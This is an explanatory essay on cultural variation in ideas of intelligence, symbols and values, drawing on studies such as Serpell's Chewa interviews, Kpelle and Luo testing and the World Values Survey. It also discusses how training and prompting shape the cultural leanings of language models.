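# Cultural differences in intelligence and symbols, and whether AI systems can reflect the values of many cultures

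## Background on intelligence, symbols, values and language models

Societies differ in which qualities they praise as intelligent, what gestures, colours and objects mean to them, and what they consider good or right. Psychologists and anthropologists have studied these differences for more than a century. In the 2020s, artificial intelligence researchers began asking whether a language model can answer in ways that people from many societies would recognise as their own. A language model is a computer system that learns from a very large body of text how to continue any text it receives.

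### Three separate claims

Writing on the subject often fails to separate three claims that each need their own evidence: that intelligence takes different forms in different societies, that the meanings of symbols also vary between societies, and that an AI system can, or should, reflect the values of many societies.

To support the claim about intelligence, a researcher can ask people what they mean when they call someone clever, or can give the same tasks in several places and compare the results. The comparison can include whether scores on different tasks share a common component, which psychologists call the general factor. The two methods may give different results, since two societies could use the word "clever" differently while their members' minds work alike. The claim about symbols is easier to check, because a researcher can show people in several places the same sign and ask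 what it means.

Researchers can compare an AI system's answers with people's to determine whether it can reflect many societies' values, but whether it should is a moral question that surveys can't settle. The word "reflect" is also ambiguous. It could mean presenting the full range of reasonable answers, answering faithfully from one perspective on request, or giving each answer as often as a population gives it.

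Even large cultural differences in intelligence and symbols would not show whether AI systems can reflect the values of many cultures. A model may have been trained on too little text from a society to reproduce its values. Or it may have been trained on plenty and correctly explain what a red envelope means at Lunar New Year, while its advice on whether a grown son should move in with his ageing parents resembles an American columnist's. There is also a moral question, because the fact that most people in a place hold a value does not settle whether an AI system should repeat it to neighbours who reject it. These questions would remain even if intelligence were the same everywhere, since people would still disagree about matters such as divorce.

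### Culture, symbol and value

By 1952, the anthropologists Kroeber and Kluckhohn had found 164 definitions of culture (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016, *Does Country Equate with Culture?*). Most share the idea that a culture is the meanings, norms and practices that a group has in common and passes on. In a Japanese home, for example, guests leave their shoes at the entrance. Children there pick up this habit, and the feeling about indoor floors that goes with it, long before anyone explains it.

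A symbol is a sign, such as a gesture, colour, image or word, whose meaning depends on a shared convention. A plain gold ring on the fourth finger means "married" only because people agree that it does. Many Britons wear it on the left hand and many Germans on the right, so a visitor who knows only one convention can look at the wrong hand and conclude that a married person is single.

A value is a standard by which people judge what is good, right or worth pursuing. Two parents on the same street hold different values if one thinks a child should above all learn to work hard and the other thinks she should above all learn to use her imagination.

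Many anthropologists distrust tidy definitions of this sort. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) traces this distrust to Franz Boas, who argued in 1911 against describing a people by a list of traits, and to Clifford Geertz, who described culture in 1973 as "webs of significance" that people weave. In Geertz's view, researchers learn about a culture by working out what an act means to the people present, who may disagree about it. Such interpretations are hard to turn into a score. AlKhamissi and colleagues examined 20 cultural benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI systems) and concluded that most prominent ones treat culture either as facts about foods and holidays or as attitudes that a pollster could collect.

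### Why countries stand in for cultures

Researchers who measure culture across the world have to decide where one culture ends and the next begins, and most settle for national borders, partly for convenience. In 1980 Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, published average value scores for whole countries, which researchers who could not afford a survey could use instead. Taras and colleagues regret that Hofstede's questionnaire, which covered values, largely turned research on culture into research on values.

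There is also a reasonable argument for using countries, since schools, laws and media are mostly national and people who grow up under the same ones may share values. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, found some support for this argument in surveys from 65 societies. Members of different religions within one society differed much less from each other than the societies did, and the authors credit schools and mass media with passing on a national culture.

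A country can stand in for a culture, though, only if its residents resemble one another and differ from people elsewhere. Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80% of the variation in values lay within countries. At that ratio, if two countries' averages differed by one standard deviation of all country averages, and values followed a bell curve in each, a random person from the higher-scoring country would outscore a random person from the other about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. This does not contradict Inglehart and Baker, since a country can be a better guide to someone's values than religion is and still be a poor guide.

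National averages also hide cultural differences in countries whose borders colonial governments drew. Britain created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience. In such regions, a country may contain several cultures or only part of one. Taras and colleagues suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions or social classes than of countries.

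AI researchers use an even rougher substitute for culture. According to *CultureMINE* (2026), a review of research on the cultural abilities of language systems, 72.8% of the papers it covers use language as the main stand-in for culture, 22.2% use a country or region, and only 5% use anything else. But people who share a language can differ in culture. In an example from *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), a health question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a community health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, and these people differ in their beliefs about illness and in the clinics they can reach. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) argues that such substitutes are useful as long as nobody mistakes the part of culture they capture for the whole. That seems right, since a study can place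 a model nearer to the American average than to the Egyptian one without showing how well the model would serve a lawyer in Cairo or a farmer in Aswan.

### The World Values Survey and its map

Many of the national averages in this research come from the World Values Survey, which academics in each participating country carry out with a common questionnaire. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports that the survey has gathered the views of over 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981. Its topics include family, religion, gender, tolerance, trust and happiness. The eighth round began in Canada and Thailand in January 2024, and the organisers hope to reach more than 80 countries. Each national team's duties include raising the money for fieldwork (World Values Survey, 2025).

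The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel turned the answers into a map. Their method, factor analysis, looks for answers that tend to go together across countries and replaces them with a few composite scores. In an article that set out to predict survey results before anyone had collected them, Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, describe the two scores that result:

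- **Traditional to secular-rational.** Societies at the traditional end stress religion, deference to authority, ties between parents and children, and national pride, and they reject divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. Societies at the secular-rational end lean the other way on all of these.
- **Survival to self-expression.** At the survival end people put economic and physical security first, trust others less, and are less tolerant of foreigners and homosexuals. At the self-expression end they give more weight to well-being and quality of life, and would sooner teach a child imagination and tolerance than hard work.

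Each country is one point on the map. Rich societies tend to sit at the upper right (secular and self-expressive) and poor ones at the lower left. History also affects a country's position. English-speaking countries are more traditional than expected from their wealth, and decades of communist rule left societies more secular but also more concerned with survival. The two scores account for over half of the differences between countries on more than twenty measures of basic values, but they leave a good deal unexplained.

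Inglehart and Welzel tried to separate the effects of wealth and culture on where societies fall on the map. On the traditional to secular axis, economic variables alone explain 33% of the variation between societies, cultural heritage alone explains 56%, and the two together explain 76%. On the survival to self-expression axis, economic variables alone explain 76%, and adding heritage raises the figure only to 79%. Wealth and heritage overlap, since Protestant Europe is rich and South Asia is not, so nobody can separate their effects exactly. Still, when a model's answers are far from those of a poor country on the survival to self-expression axis, much of that distance may reflect a difference in wealth.

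Inglehart and Welzel admit that the early survey rounds over-represented richer societies, because colleagues and funding were harder to find in poor ones. Before the 1999–2001 round, the only predominantly Islamic societies in the data were Turkey, Albania, Azerbaijan, Bangladesh and Pakistan, and the first three had lived under governments that worked hard to reduce the influence of Islam.

In a note on the latest edition of the *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the World Values Survey's organisers describe the drift towards the map's upper right as an "emancipatory moral progression". This is a value judgement, since someone who thinks religion and family duty should come first could accept all the data and still deny that the movement is progress. The judgement matters once AI researchers use the survey as their picture of what humanity values.

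### How a language model comes to express values

A language model expresses a value when its answers favour one side of a question on which people disagree, whether or not the model believes anything. This leaning develops in three steps.

Developers train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to make the right word more likely. Given the words "A good daughter always", the model will tend to continue as similar sentences in the collection did. The societies that publish the most text in the languages the developer gathered therefore have the most influence on its answers. Adding text in other languages may not solve this, because text in one culture's language can carry another culture's assumptions. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026),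 a study of how well models predict Europeans' survey answers, cites work from 2024 in which Arabic and multilingual models favoured Western over Arab cultural entities even on tasks in Arabic. This may be partly because Arabic writing also discusses Western people and products.

**Preference training.** After only that first step, a model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Developers therefore ask raters which of two answers is better, train a second system to score answers based on those choices, and adjust the model until its answers score well. One culture's assumptions can enter through the choice of raters and the guidelines that define "better" for them.

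Values can also enter a model through the way developers combine raters' preferences into a single score. Suppose that 70 raters in 100 prefer a blunt way of declining a dinner invitation and 30 prefer a roundabout one. A single score ranks the blunt answer higher, and a model that developers train hard on that score will give it nearly every time, rather than 70 times in 100. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, finds the same compression in how companies report results: OpenAI summarised its 2022 InstructGPT model with one "win rate" that merges many people's differing judgements. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* cites a 2023 finding that models trained on raters' preferences correspond most closely to wealthier, educated and politically liberal Americans.

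After training, a model receives instructions every time someone uses it, often from the company whose product it runs in, which the user seldom sees, and then from the user. Naming a country in these instructions shifts the model's answers away from its defaults. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three models and found that stating the user's country made the advice of all three less individualist, by between 0.5 and 1.2 standard deviations. The comparison prompts that named no country came only from the United States, so some of that gap reflects differences between countries rather than the effect of naming one. The advice of one model, Claude, became slightly less individualist still when the prompt was also in the user's own language.

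Naming a country in an instruction does not always bring a model culturally closer to that country. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) scores the cultural distance between models and countries. An instruction for Japan cut DeepSeek V3.1's distance from Japan from about 252 to 98. The same instruction increased GPT-5's distance from the United States from 87 to 318 but barely changed its distance from Japan, which went from 255 to 253. This may be because a country's name leads the model to draw on what people commonly say about the country. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* cites earlier research in which people agreed with one another about national characters, but their views did not match the measured averages.

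Small changes in wording can also affect a model's answers. In May 2022, Johnson asked LaMDA, a Google model, near-equivalent questions about family, and a change as small as replacing "not important" with "unimportant" could produce a different answer. LaMDA is an early system, but anyone who infers a model's values from its reply to a single question still runs the risk that a different wording would have produced a different answer.

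### Narrow samples in psychology

Long before language models existed, psychologists also drew their data from a narrow group, university students who were mostly American. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) named this problem WEIRD, which stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They cited a count of participants in leading journals of six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007. It found that 68% came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses. Henrich and his colleagues estimated that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a random person from outside the West.

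*We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010), a post on the blog Neuroanthropology, separates two claims in the paper by Henrich and colleagues. The first is that the samples are narrow, which can be checked by counting and is hard to dispute. The second, more controversial claim is that people from WEIRD societies are also unusual, often at the far end of the human range. Henrich and colleagues support it with comparative studies of perception, fairness, cooperation, reasoning and the heritability of IQ. One study from the 1960s used the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. Researchers adjusted the lines until people judged them to be the same length. The adjustment needed varied between societies, although many psychologists had thought vision was the least likely place to find such differences.

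The paper claims less than its reputation suggests. It predicts that people everywhere share much of their psychology, and it takes no position on whether the differences come from culture, environment or genes. It also leaves personal values out of its review because researchers already expect values to vary. The complaint therefore applies much more directly to the claim about intelligence, where psychologists have often generalised from students to all humans, than to any claim about values.

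Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, accept the point about samples but question the comparisons between societies. They use the example of economic games, in which players typically divide real money with strangers. Players in different societies behave differently, but this may be because they interpret the situation differently. One player may see a test of fairness where another sees a gift that creates a debt. The same doubt applies to any intelligence test that a psychologist takes from one society and uses in another.

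## Interviews on what different societies call intelligent

Since about 1970, some researchers have asked people in different societies what they mean by intelligence, rather than giving them a test from another society that already assumes a definition. The researchers ask which words people use for someone clever, what clever people do, and which of the children they know could be trusted with a job. The answers make up a society's conception of intelligence.

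Some researchers also collect long lists of what people expect of an intelligent person, have others rate the items, and group them by factor analysis, the method behind the World Values Survey's map. The resulting factors describe opinions about intelligence. If tact and modesty fall into the same factor in Taipei, this shows how the raters think about the two qualities, but not whether tactful people there are modest.

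### Choosing a child for an errand in Zambia

Robert Serpell, a psychologist at the University of Zambia, did some of the most detailed work of this kind. *Cultural Challenges for the Design of Schooling* (Serpell, 2007) describes how he and his colleagues followed 50 children for fourteen years in Katete, a district of eastern Zambia where Chewa families live by subsistence farming. Serpell worried that his questions would steer villagers towards a school's idea of ability. So the interviewers, who taught at the national university and a local primary school, told villagers that every society has its own views on raising children and that they had come to learn.

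For each interview, the researchers brought together several children of about the same age, checked that the adult being interviewed knew each of them by name, and described a situation from village life. In one, a woman washing clothes by the stream finds that the place where she usually dries them is muddy. The interviewer asked which of the girls she would send to look for another place, and then asked the adult to explain the choice. Some adults first mentioned age or position in the family. The interviewers then pointed out that the children were all of similar age and from the same community, and asked for another reason.

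Serpell compares the procedure to two people looking at a landscape from different spots. Both can point at a child near the fire in front of them, and both see the same mountain on the horizon. Between the fire and the mountain, one cannot see where a path leads and the other cannot see a sack leaning against a tree. In the interviews, both sides could point at real children, and both accepted that adults may give children chores. They were most likely to misunderstand each other over the words for what makes a child suitable, which correspond to the middle of the landscape.

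The Chewa word closest to "intelligence" is *nzelu*. Serpell defined it as a blend of quickness of mind and social responsibility, according to Hunger for Culture's *Intelligence and Schooling*, a review of his 1993 book on the study. When villagers ranked the children by *nzelu*, they considered whether an adult could send the child on a demanding errand, and whether the child was trustworthy, attentive and cooperative. In *Understanding Human Abilities in Sub-Saharan African Settings*, Mpofu, Ntinda and Oakland (2012) class *nzelu* (wisdom) and *chenjela* (aptitude) as mental, and *tumikila* (responsibility) and *khulupilika* (trustworthiness) as social. They describe responsibility as something the Chewa value alongside *nzelu*, whereas Serpell includes it in the meaning of *nzelu*.

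Mpofu and colleagues report that the adults' choices predicted which children performed well at village tasks, but that performance at those tasks did not correlate with achievement at school. They take this to mean that schools cultivate different abilities from those a farming village needs, though they add that some pupils are good at both. They give no figures for the result, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is. Part of the result may also have a simpler explanation, since a child whom everyone trusts with chores may have less time for schoolwork.

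The question about the errand could have produced some of the emphasis on responsibility. A parent in Ohio choosing a teenage babysitter would probably mention reliability before wit, without thinking of reliability as part of intelligence. The rankings by *nzelu* are better evidence, because there the villagers were applying the word itself. The emphasis on responsibility is also more credible because the interviewers were teachers, so villagers who wanted to please them had a reason to talk about schoolwork instead. But Serpell writes that his team negotiated the final set of qualities with the villagers, so the set is partly the researchers' own work.

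### The Luo and their neighbours

Researchers have recorded similar vocabularies elsewhere in Africa. In 2001 Elena Grigorenko and colleagues, including Sternberg, published a study of a Luo village in Kenya. *Cultural Explorations of Human Intelligence Around the World* (Sternberg, 2002) reviews the study and lists four words that make up the villagers' conception of intelligence. Mpofu and colleagues list the same four words but translate one of them quite differently.

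| Luo word | Sternberg | Mpofu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| *rieko* | knowledge and skills | smartness, knowledge, skill, competence, power |
| *luoro* | respect | respect and care for others, including obedience and sharing |
| *winjo* | grasp of how to handle real-life problems | proper deference to adults, elders and people in authority |
| *paro* | initiative | inventiveness, creativity, persistence |

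One or two of the four words concern how a person treats others, depending on whose translation of *winjo* one accepts. Both translations could be right, just as an English-speaking parent who complains that a child "never listens" may mean that the child does not understand or that she does not obey.

Luo speakers also distinguish kinds of *rieko* by setting. School *rieko* is ability at schoolwork, and *rieko mzungu* is competence with the white man's technology. According to Mpofu and colleagues, only school *rieko* was associated with academic achievement. The villagers therefore have a name for the ability that schools reward, but treat it as one part of intelligence. Sternberg and others later tested Luo children's herbal knowledge to see how a skill the village valued compared with scores on conventional mental tests.

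Shona and Ndebele people in Zimbabwe told Mpofu that intelligence involves wisdom and social responsibility, and that a person's true ability must serve a praiseworthy social purpose. They also described intelligence in terms of problem-solving, success in life and superior educational qualifications, so their ideas of it included success in school.

In *The Concept of Intelligence Among the Lozi People of Zambia's Western Province*, Simatende (2013) interviewed traditional office-holders, women and young people, and found that the Lozi distinguish inborn from acquired intelligence. Acquired intelligence includes academic ability, responsibility to the family and economic independence. He concluded that Lozi ideas of intelligence were broader than what the national school examination measures, and more concerned with social responsibility. Serpell supervised this dissertation, so it is not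 a wholly independent confirmation of Serpell's own findings among the Chewa.

The wording of an interview question can also suggest the answer. Mpofu and colleagues describe a 1974 study in which Wober asked Baganda and Batoro villagers in Uganda to describe intelligence with reference to behaviour that benefits the group. The villagers described it as something social. If Wober worded the question that way, their answer is weak evidence that they would have described intelligence as social without the prompt.

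### Lay people in Taiwan and the United States

In a 1997 study, Yang and Sternberg found that Taiwanese people's conception of intelligence had five factors: thinking ability, competence in dealing with other people, competence in dealing with oneself, intellectual self-assertion (displaying one's intelligence) and intellectual self-effacement (playing it down).

In a 1981 study by Sternberg and others, lay people in the United States had a conception of intelligence with three factors: practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence. The number of factors depends partly on which descriptions researchers ask people to rate and when they stop splitting the clusters, so the five factors found in Taiwan don't show that the Taiwanese idea of intelligence is richer.

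Writers on Chewa or Lozi ideas of intelligence usually contrast them with Western intelligence tests, which compares lay people in one society with professionals in another. Ordinary Americans also count social competence as part of intelligence, and Sternberg remarks that lay conceptions are a good deal broader than those of psychologists who believe in a general factor. The villagers' views look less exotic when compared with those of ordinary Americans, although the villagers seem to give more weight to responsibility and obedience.

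Sternberg adds that conventional tests measure only the first of the three American factors, practical problem-solving. This is hard to reconcile with his own research in Kenya, where he used a vocabulary scale as a conventional measure. His broader criticism that such tests miss social competence does not depend on this claim.

### Parents and teachers in San Jose

Conceptions of intelligence can differ within one city, and the difference may affect how well children do in school. In a study published in 1993, Okagaki and Sternberg found that 359 parents in San Jose, California, differed by ethnic group in what they meant by intelligence. The closer the parents' conception was to that of their children's teachers, the better the children did in school.

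Sternberg's explanation is that teachers value pupils who show the qualities the teachers associate with intelligence. Suppose a teacher thinks bright children speak up, but a girl's parents think bright children listen first. The girl may seem slow to her teacher even if she understands the lesson.

However, parents and teachers who agree about intelligence may also have similar education or incomes, or speak the same language at home, and any of these could help a child at school. Parents who share the teachers' view may also train their children in skills that help with reading and arithmetic. Having strangers mark the children's work without knowing who wrote it could help separate these explanations. If the advantage came only from the teachers' impressions, it should mostly disappear.

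### Why the answers differ

If Chewa villagers and American shoppers mean different things by their words for intelligence, the two groups might have different abilities, or they might have the same abilities but value different ones. Or the researchers might have paired words that do not correspond.

Interviews alone cannot show that abilities differ between societies, because people with the same abilities may use the word "intelligent" differently. Sternberg uses lay conceptions of intelligence, alongside test results, to argue that there is more to intelligence than the general factor. The lay conceptions add little to this argument, because they show that many people use the word for more than the tests measure. A defender of the general factor can agree and reply that he is studying something narrower. The Chewa result about village tasks is more relevant because it concerns what children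 did. But it distinguishes two sets of skills among children in one district, so it does not show that Chewa and American minds differ.

The evidence fits a difference in priorities better. Chewa and Luo speakers have separate words for mental ability and for responsibility or respect, so they can evidently tell these qualities apart. Sternberg himself holds that the components of intelligence are universal but that people apply them to different content. A family that needs someone to watch a pot on the fire has good reason to value attentiveness. Priorities can also shift with the situation. Mpofu and colleagues report that school counsellors in Botswana, when asked what pupils need to succeed at school, rated mental aptitude highest, with an average of 4.05 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for community norms and 3.62 for socialisation. The same counsellors might well rank these qualities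 differently if asked what makes a good neighbour.

Translation probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. Mpofu and colleagues translate *nzelu* as "wisdom", and English speakers also expect a wise person to behave well towards others. Few would call a successful swindler wise, though many would call him clever. A researcher who compared *nzelu* with "wisdom" instead of "intelligence" would therefore have found a smaller difference between the Chewa and the English. Because of this problem, Serpell compared the Chewa terms with words in English, French, Baoule, Bemba and several other African languages, and found both similarities and differences.

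Asking about awkward cases could help separate what a word means from what adults value in a child. A researcher might describe a girl who is quick but cannot be trusted, and ask whether she has *nzelu*. If adults say she has none, trustworthiness is part of what the word means. If they say she has plenty but they would still send her sister to the stream, the word means something closer to "cleverness", and the adults want more than cleverness from a child.

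### Intelligence and good conduct

If Serpell's definition is right, calling a Chewa girl intelligent partly means that other people can rely on her. The speaker is praising her conduct as well as describing her mind, which makes the description partly a value judgment. A quick-witted boy who cheated his grandmother would fall short in *nzelu* because of how he used his wits. The Shona and Ndebele view that true ability serves a good social purpose also makes calling someone able partly a value judgment.

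Some disagreements about who is intelligent are therefore disagreements about how people should behave. If a boy asks his grandfather to justify an order, one adult may take the question as a sign of a lively mind, while another may think an intelligent child would have shown more respect. Further tests of the boy's reasoning may not settle their disagreement.

A narrower definition of intelligence is skill in reaching goals, whatever the goals are. Sternberg's theory of "successful intelligence" comes close to this. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve success in life by one's own standards, within one's sociocultural context. Under this definition the standards don't have to be good, so a swindler who wants to be rich and succeeds by studying his victims carefully could qualify as intelligent.

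The narrower definition lets people call a dangerous person intelligent, which is useful to anyone trying to stop him. It can also apply in both a village and a city without assuming that people in both want the same things. But when success is judged against a person's own goals, someone who aims low and succeeds may count as more intelligent than someone who attempts a hard problem and fails. Judging success by personal standards isn't culturally neutral either. The Zimbabweans who told Mpofu that ability must serve others would presumably want the community's standards to count too.

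The choice of definition also affects whether people would call an AI system intelligent. Someone who used the goal-reaching definition would say a system became more intelligent as it got better at whatever task it was given, even fraud. Someone who used *nzelu* in Serpell's sense could agree about what the system can do but disagree that it is intelligent, because she would also want to know whether people could trust it with the task.

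## Mental tests given in different societies

Since the 1960s, psychologists have given people in different societies the same mental tasks to see whether they think alike. A low score is hard to interpret because the person may lack the ability, may never have seen a task of that kind, or may see no reason to do it the way the tester wants.

### Cards, word lists and logic problems in Liberia

In the 1960s John Gay and Michael Cole worked with the Kpelle, a farming people in Liberia. They gave adults who had never been to school a set of cards that varied in shape, colour and number, and asked them to sort the cards by each of these in turn. Everyone managed the first sort. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) report in *The cultural construction of "executive function"* that 35% did not make a second sort and 84% did not make a third, although they had unlimited time and explanations. In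 industrial countries, children can usually re-sort cards like these by the age of five. The Kpelle adults coped well in their own society, where they had never had a reason to re-sort cards.

In 1975 Joseph Glick, a colleague of Gay and Cole, told a now well-known story suggesting that some Kpelle could sort in the Western way but thought it foolish. The task used household objects instead of cards, and the tester expected piles of food, tools and so on. People instead paired things that are used together, such as a knife and an orange, and said a wise man would do it that way. When the exasperated tester asked how a fool would do it, they sorted the objects into the piles he had expected. This is an anecdote, with no count of how many people answered this way. It also doesn't explain the results with the cards, which people sorted once in a way the testers accepted before stopping.

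There is better evidence that Kpelle performance depended on how the tester asked. *Culture and Thought* (Cole and Scribner, 1974) describes experiments in which people heard 20 familiar words five times and recalled as many as they could after each hearing. The words named foods, tools, clothes and utensils, in mixed order. American children improved quickly and tended to recall the words in groups. The Kpelle recalled hardly more words after the fifth hearing than after the first, and telling them the names of the four categories made little difference. But when the experimenter asked a separate Kpelle group for one category at a time, first all the clothes, then all the tools, recall was very high from the start. It stayed high on the fifth trial, when the experimenter stopped prompting. This group had heard the words in the same way as the other Kpelle participants, who had therefore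 probably stored far more words than they recalled but lacked a way to retrieve them.

Logic problems gave a similar result. Traditional Kpelle adults answered 33% of them correctly, often for the wrong reasons, while young adults in high school answered 90% correctly. The traditional adults tended to ignore the premises and answer from what they knew about the world. Gay then put a problem into a folk tale, in which two suitors threaten to kill a man unless one of them marries his daughter. One says the man must take money and sickness, the other says he must take money or sickness, and the listener must say which suitor he should choose. On tales like this one, the Kpelle gave wrong answers no more often than American college students, but they gave fewer right ones because a fifth of their answers were irrelevant. Most of the irrelevant answers came when both gifts were bad, and some people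 said they would rather die than accept either suitor.

Cole and Scribner found no evidence in such studies of a separate "primitive" logic. They also warned psychologists not to conclude from a poor score that a person lacks the mental process being tested. The word-list experiment supports this warning, because groups that had heard the same words did badly or well depending on how the experimenter asked for them.

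### Herbal medicine in a Kenyan village

Psychologists can also build a test around a skill that local people already value. Sternberg, Nokes and colleagues (2001), in *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence*, did this with 85 children aged 12 to 15 among the Luo of western Kenya. The Luo's words for intelligence cover more than schoolwork. Most children there have parasitic infections at any given time, and they treat themselves or others with herbs about once a week. The researchers tested whether the children could identify the medicines and say where each came from, what it treated and how much to take. The children also took Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices, a standard test of abstract reasoning in which they complete patterns, and vocabulary tests in English and in Dholuo, their home language.

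The researchers then calculated correlations between the tests. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1, positive when people who do well on one test tend to do well on the other, and negative when they tend to do worse. Knowledge of herbs did not correlate with abstract reasoning, and it correlated negatively with vocabulary. The general pattern held after the researchers adjusted for the families' social and economic position. With 85 children, a correlation must be at least about 0.21 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The negative correlation with vocabulary may therefore not have been strong, and the study could easily have missed a weak positive correlation with reasoning.

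Sternberg attributes the result to how children spend their time. Most children in the village leave school before graduating and then farm or do other work that makes little use of schooling, so many families prefer to teach them what they will need. Children who spend more time learning about plants have less time for English vocabulary, and vice versa.

Sternberg argues that every intelligence test measures acquired skills, in reply to the objection that the herb test measures what children have learned and not how intelligent they are. Vocabulary tests plainly measure acquired skills. Scores on abstract reasoning tests have risen by about 9 IQ points per generation, faster than vocabulary scores and too fast for genetic change to explain, so he concludes that people also acquire abstract reasoning skills from their surroundings.

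The reply shows that no test is free of learning, but it doesn't remove the objection. How easily a child learns new things is still a separate question, and a child may know many plants because an aunt was a healer. Sternberg explains the negative correlation by how children spend their time, which makes it more natural to read the result as being about knowledge. A test of how quickly children learned remedies that were new to all of them would have measured practical ability better.

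Two other studies that Sternberg cites avoid this weakness by using the same underlying sums in both settings. Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann found in 1985 that Brazilian street children who could do the arithmetic they needed for their small businesses often failed at school arithmetic, and did worse the more abstractly it was presented. Jean Lave found the same pattern among housewives in Berkeley, California, who compared prices correctly in a supermarket but could not do equivalent problems in a classroom. So the effect of setting is not confined to poor countries, and someone who gets a sum wrong in a classroom may still be able to do it elsewhere.

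### Ten minutes of instruction in Tanzania

If unfamiliarity with a test lowers scores, a little practice should raise them, and may raise some children's scores more than others'. Sternberg and his colleagues tested this with 358 young schoolchildren near Bagamoyo in Tanzania. The children sorted shapes on a board, solved problems like "A is taller than B, B is taller than C", and played Twenty Questions. They then had five to ten minutes of instruction on each test and took it again. Their scores rose more than those of 100 children who took the tests twice without instruction.

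The ranking of the children also changed. First and second scores correlated at about 0.8 among children without instruction, but only about 0.3 among those with it. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of any two children on the first test would still be ahead on the second about 60% of the time with instruction, compared with about 80% without it and 50% by chance.

The second scores predicted performance on other mental tasks better than the first scores did, which is a reason to trust them more. The changed ranking alone wouldn't be enough, since the lesson may have taught some children a trick for one particular test. The better predictions suggest that the first scores partly reflected how used the children were to being tested. Selecting pupils by the first scores would have turned away many children who should have been accepted.

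### Executive function with and without school

Psychologists use the term executive function for the abilities people use to control their attention and behaviour, such as holding information in mind, resisting a habit and switching between rules. Nearly all the data on these abilities come from what Kroupin and colleagues call "schooled worlds", industrial societies where everyone goes to school, yet many psychologists treat the abilities and the standard tests of them as universal. Narrow samples are a familiar problem in psychology, and the problem is acute here. Of 26 studies that compared cultures on these tests, only three included people with limited schooling.

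Kroupin and colleagues tested four groups of children:

- **Britain:** 76 children aged 3 to 15, with an average age of 7.7.
- **Bolivia:** 73 Tsimane children aged 5 to 17, who went to school but often shared no language with their teachers.
- **Kunene, schooled:** 70 children aged 6 to 18 from the Kunene region, on the border of Namibia and Angola, who attended good schools.
- **Kunene, unschooled:** 64 children aged 5 to 17 from the same closely related peoples (Himba, Twa and Zemba), who had never been to school.

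Each child did five tasks. In card switching, the child sorts cards by one feature, such as colour, and then sorts the same cards by another, such as shape. In the hand game, the tester shows a fist or an open palm, and the child first copies it and then makes the opposite gesture. In verbal fluency, the child names as many things of one kind, such as animals, as possible in two minutes. The last two tasks are repeating a list of unrelated words in the same order and repeating a list in reverse.

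| Task and measure | Britain | Kunene, schooled | Bolivia | Kunene, unschooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card switching: children over 10 who kept to the old rule | 0% | 2% | 19% | 35% |
| Hand game: correct gestures out of 15, compared with Britain | – | 1.6 fewer | 1.8 fewer | 3.1 fewer |
| Verbal fluency: words named, compared with Britain | – | 13.1 fewer | 15.0 fewer | 14.8 fewer |
| Forward recall: words repeated, compared with Britain | – | 1.2 fewer | 0.9 fewer | 1.4 fewer |
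| Backward recall: children who reversed at least two words | 100% | 91% | probably 50% | probably 22% |

The comparisons with Britain on the hand game, verbal fluency and forward recall control for age and sex. On forward recall, 27 of the 76 British children repeated more than four words, compared with 7 of the 207 children in the other three groups, even though the British children were the youngest on average. People can hold roughly four items in working memory without strategies such as silently rehearsing the list, so the British children may have learned such strategies.

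The two figures for backward recall are uncertain because the paper is inconsistent. In its results section, 50% of Bolivian children and 22% of unschooled Kunene children are reported to have failed the task, but according to its discussion, a large majority of children without good schooling failed. The percentages fit the discussion only if they are the shares who succeeded, in which case about 63% of the two groups together failed.

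The comparison within Kunene is the most informative because the children came from the same peoples. Those at school did reliably better at card switching, the hand game and backward recall. The differences in verbal fluency and forward recall were too small to rule out chance, and on both tests both groups were far behind the British children. The Tsimane children with poor schooling did slightly better on forward recall than the Kunene children at good schools. Schooling therefore can't explain the whole gap with Britain. Other features of industrial life, such as having parents who went to school, may explain part of it. The British sample may also have contributed to the gap, since the children's families had volunteered for a day of psychology at the University of Nottingham.

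The study also doesn't show that schooling caused the differences it found within Kunene, since parents who send their children to school may differ from those who don't. Kroupin and colleagues say that the causal role of schooling remains to be confirmed. Henrich, a co-author, made a stronger claim in Harvard Gazette's *taking a second look at executive function* (2025), where he described much of what passes for normal mental development as a product of formal education.

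Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for low scores on most of the tasks, because at least 90% of each group passed a check that they had understood. The exception was backward recall, where repeated explanations did not help many of the children. Poor nutrition, stress or genes might also lower scores. Kroupin and colleagues reply that if the card task measured the development of the brain's control systems, a third of unschooled Kunene children over ten would be behind British five-year-olds. Yet ten-year-olds there look after livestock and younger siblings, which nobody would ask of a British five-year-old. This is a good argument against a general delay on that scale, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects of health, as Kroupin and colleagues accept.

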